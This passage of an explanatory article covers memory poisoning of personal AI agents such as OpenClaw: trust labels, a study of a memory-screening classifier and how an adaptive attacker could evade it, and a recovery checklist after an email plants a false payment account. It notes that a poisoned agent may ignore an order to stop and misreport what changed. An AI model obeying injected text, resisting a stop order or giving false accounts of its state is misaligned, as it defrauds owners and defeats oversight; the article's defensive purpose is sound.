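- A tool with access to the files can still write to them directly. OpenClaw's *Provenance* acknowledges this, and the software treats handwritten notes in those files as trusted.

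The labels also limit what the agent learns. When OpenClaw saves notes before summarising a long conversation, it gives the whole file the label of the least trusted content in it, so one sentence from a web page can keep the owner's remarks in the same file out of long-term memory.

OpenClaw's developers say the research they cite doesn't validate their implementation. The closest measured result is from Ma and colleagues, who separated memory by level of trust in a similar way and stopped nearly all the attacks they tested.

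Expiry is another control, but OpenClaw applies it mainly to reminders, which lapse after 90 days by default. Its memory search also favors newer notes, halving a note's weight every 30 days. Neither rule removes a false account number from MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw normally loads regardless of age. Payment details could expire and require a fresh check, but the owner would then have to reconfirm the genuine ones too.

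Other researchers check each memory before the agent saves it. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes a system that accepts a proposed memory, holds it for human review or quarantines it, depending on the memory's source, its content and what it could affect. In September, Roy and Basu trained the system's classifiers on 700 scenarios written by GPT-4 and tested it on another 300. With the best classifier, the system made the right decision 91.7% of the time and quarantined every attack from outside.

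That perfect score is less impressive than it seems, because a fixed rule quarantines everything from an unverified outside source, regardless of content. The best version also accepted every harmless test message, so none of those can have come from an unverified outside source. The test therefore doesn't show how the system would treat honest mail from strangers. Under the rule, it would quarantine a new plumber's real account number along with a criminal's false one.

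Judging content was much harder. Roy and Basu wrote ten pairs of nearly identical requests that needed different decisions, for instance because only one had the required approval attached. None of the four classifiers got more than three pairs right, and the one with the best overall score got none. The test also didn't include attackers who adapted to the system's decisions. Such an attacker might break into a verified account instead of sending mail from unknown addresses, and the system would at most send that account's messages to a person for review.

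Muse and Dots seem to have much less public documentation of how they control changes to memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT's memory can draw on, so text from strangers could reach that memory. Dots may work differently. Muse avoids some of the risks of an open marketplace because its skills come from Meta's engineers, except for the connectors Muse writes itself.

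### Recovering from a bad update

Deleting the false email may not solve the problem, because the account number could also be in the daily notes, MEMORY.md, a skill, the current conversation or another person's agent. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* gives a similar warning that deleting a chat doesn't erase the memories made from it.

A careful recovery would go roughly like this:

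1. Turn off the heartbeat and disconnect the agent from email and payments. Do this from the bank's and mail provider's own settings, because the agent may not obey an order to stop.
2. Copy the agent's files, skills and logs before changing anything. They may be the only evidence of what it was following.
3. Compare the files with a copy from before the bad update, and look for new rules, addresses and account numbers. The agent's own account of what changed isn't reliable, since it may be working from the poisoned files.
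4. Restore the clean versions, and block the document, skill or sender that caused the problem. Otherwise the agent may fetch the same text again.
5. Start a new session, because the old context window may still contain the instruction.
6. Go through payments, sent mail and calls since the update, and warn anyone who received a wrong detail. Change any passwords the agent could have exposed.
7. Before reconnecting the accounts, ask the agent something harmless that depends on the false entry, such as where it would send the plumber's next payment.

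OpenClaw's `memory forget` command helps with the cleaning. The owner selects the sessions in which the agent picked up the bad content, and the software removes the memories it has traced to them and avoids learning from those sessions again. It doesn't remove paraphrases it hasn't tracked, direct edits to files, the original transcripts or copies held by other agents. Selecting a person instead removes memories from every session involving that person, including the useful ones. The command also deletes backups of earlier memory files, which is another reason to make a copy first.

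It can be hard to tell how far back to go for a clean copy. If the criminal's email arrived two months before the payment, last week's backup contains the false number too. OpenClaw's audit log covers only the last 30 days and records which actions took place, but not the text involved. For skills the agent wrote itself, OpenClaw keeps only the ten newest versions, so frequent small edits could displace the last good one.

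Recovery is cruder with a Dot, because the only sure way to remove a bad memory is to delete the whole Dot and lose everything else it has learned.
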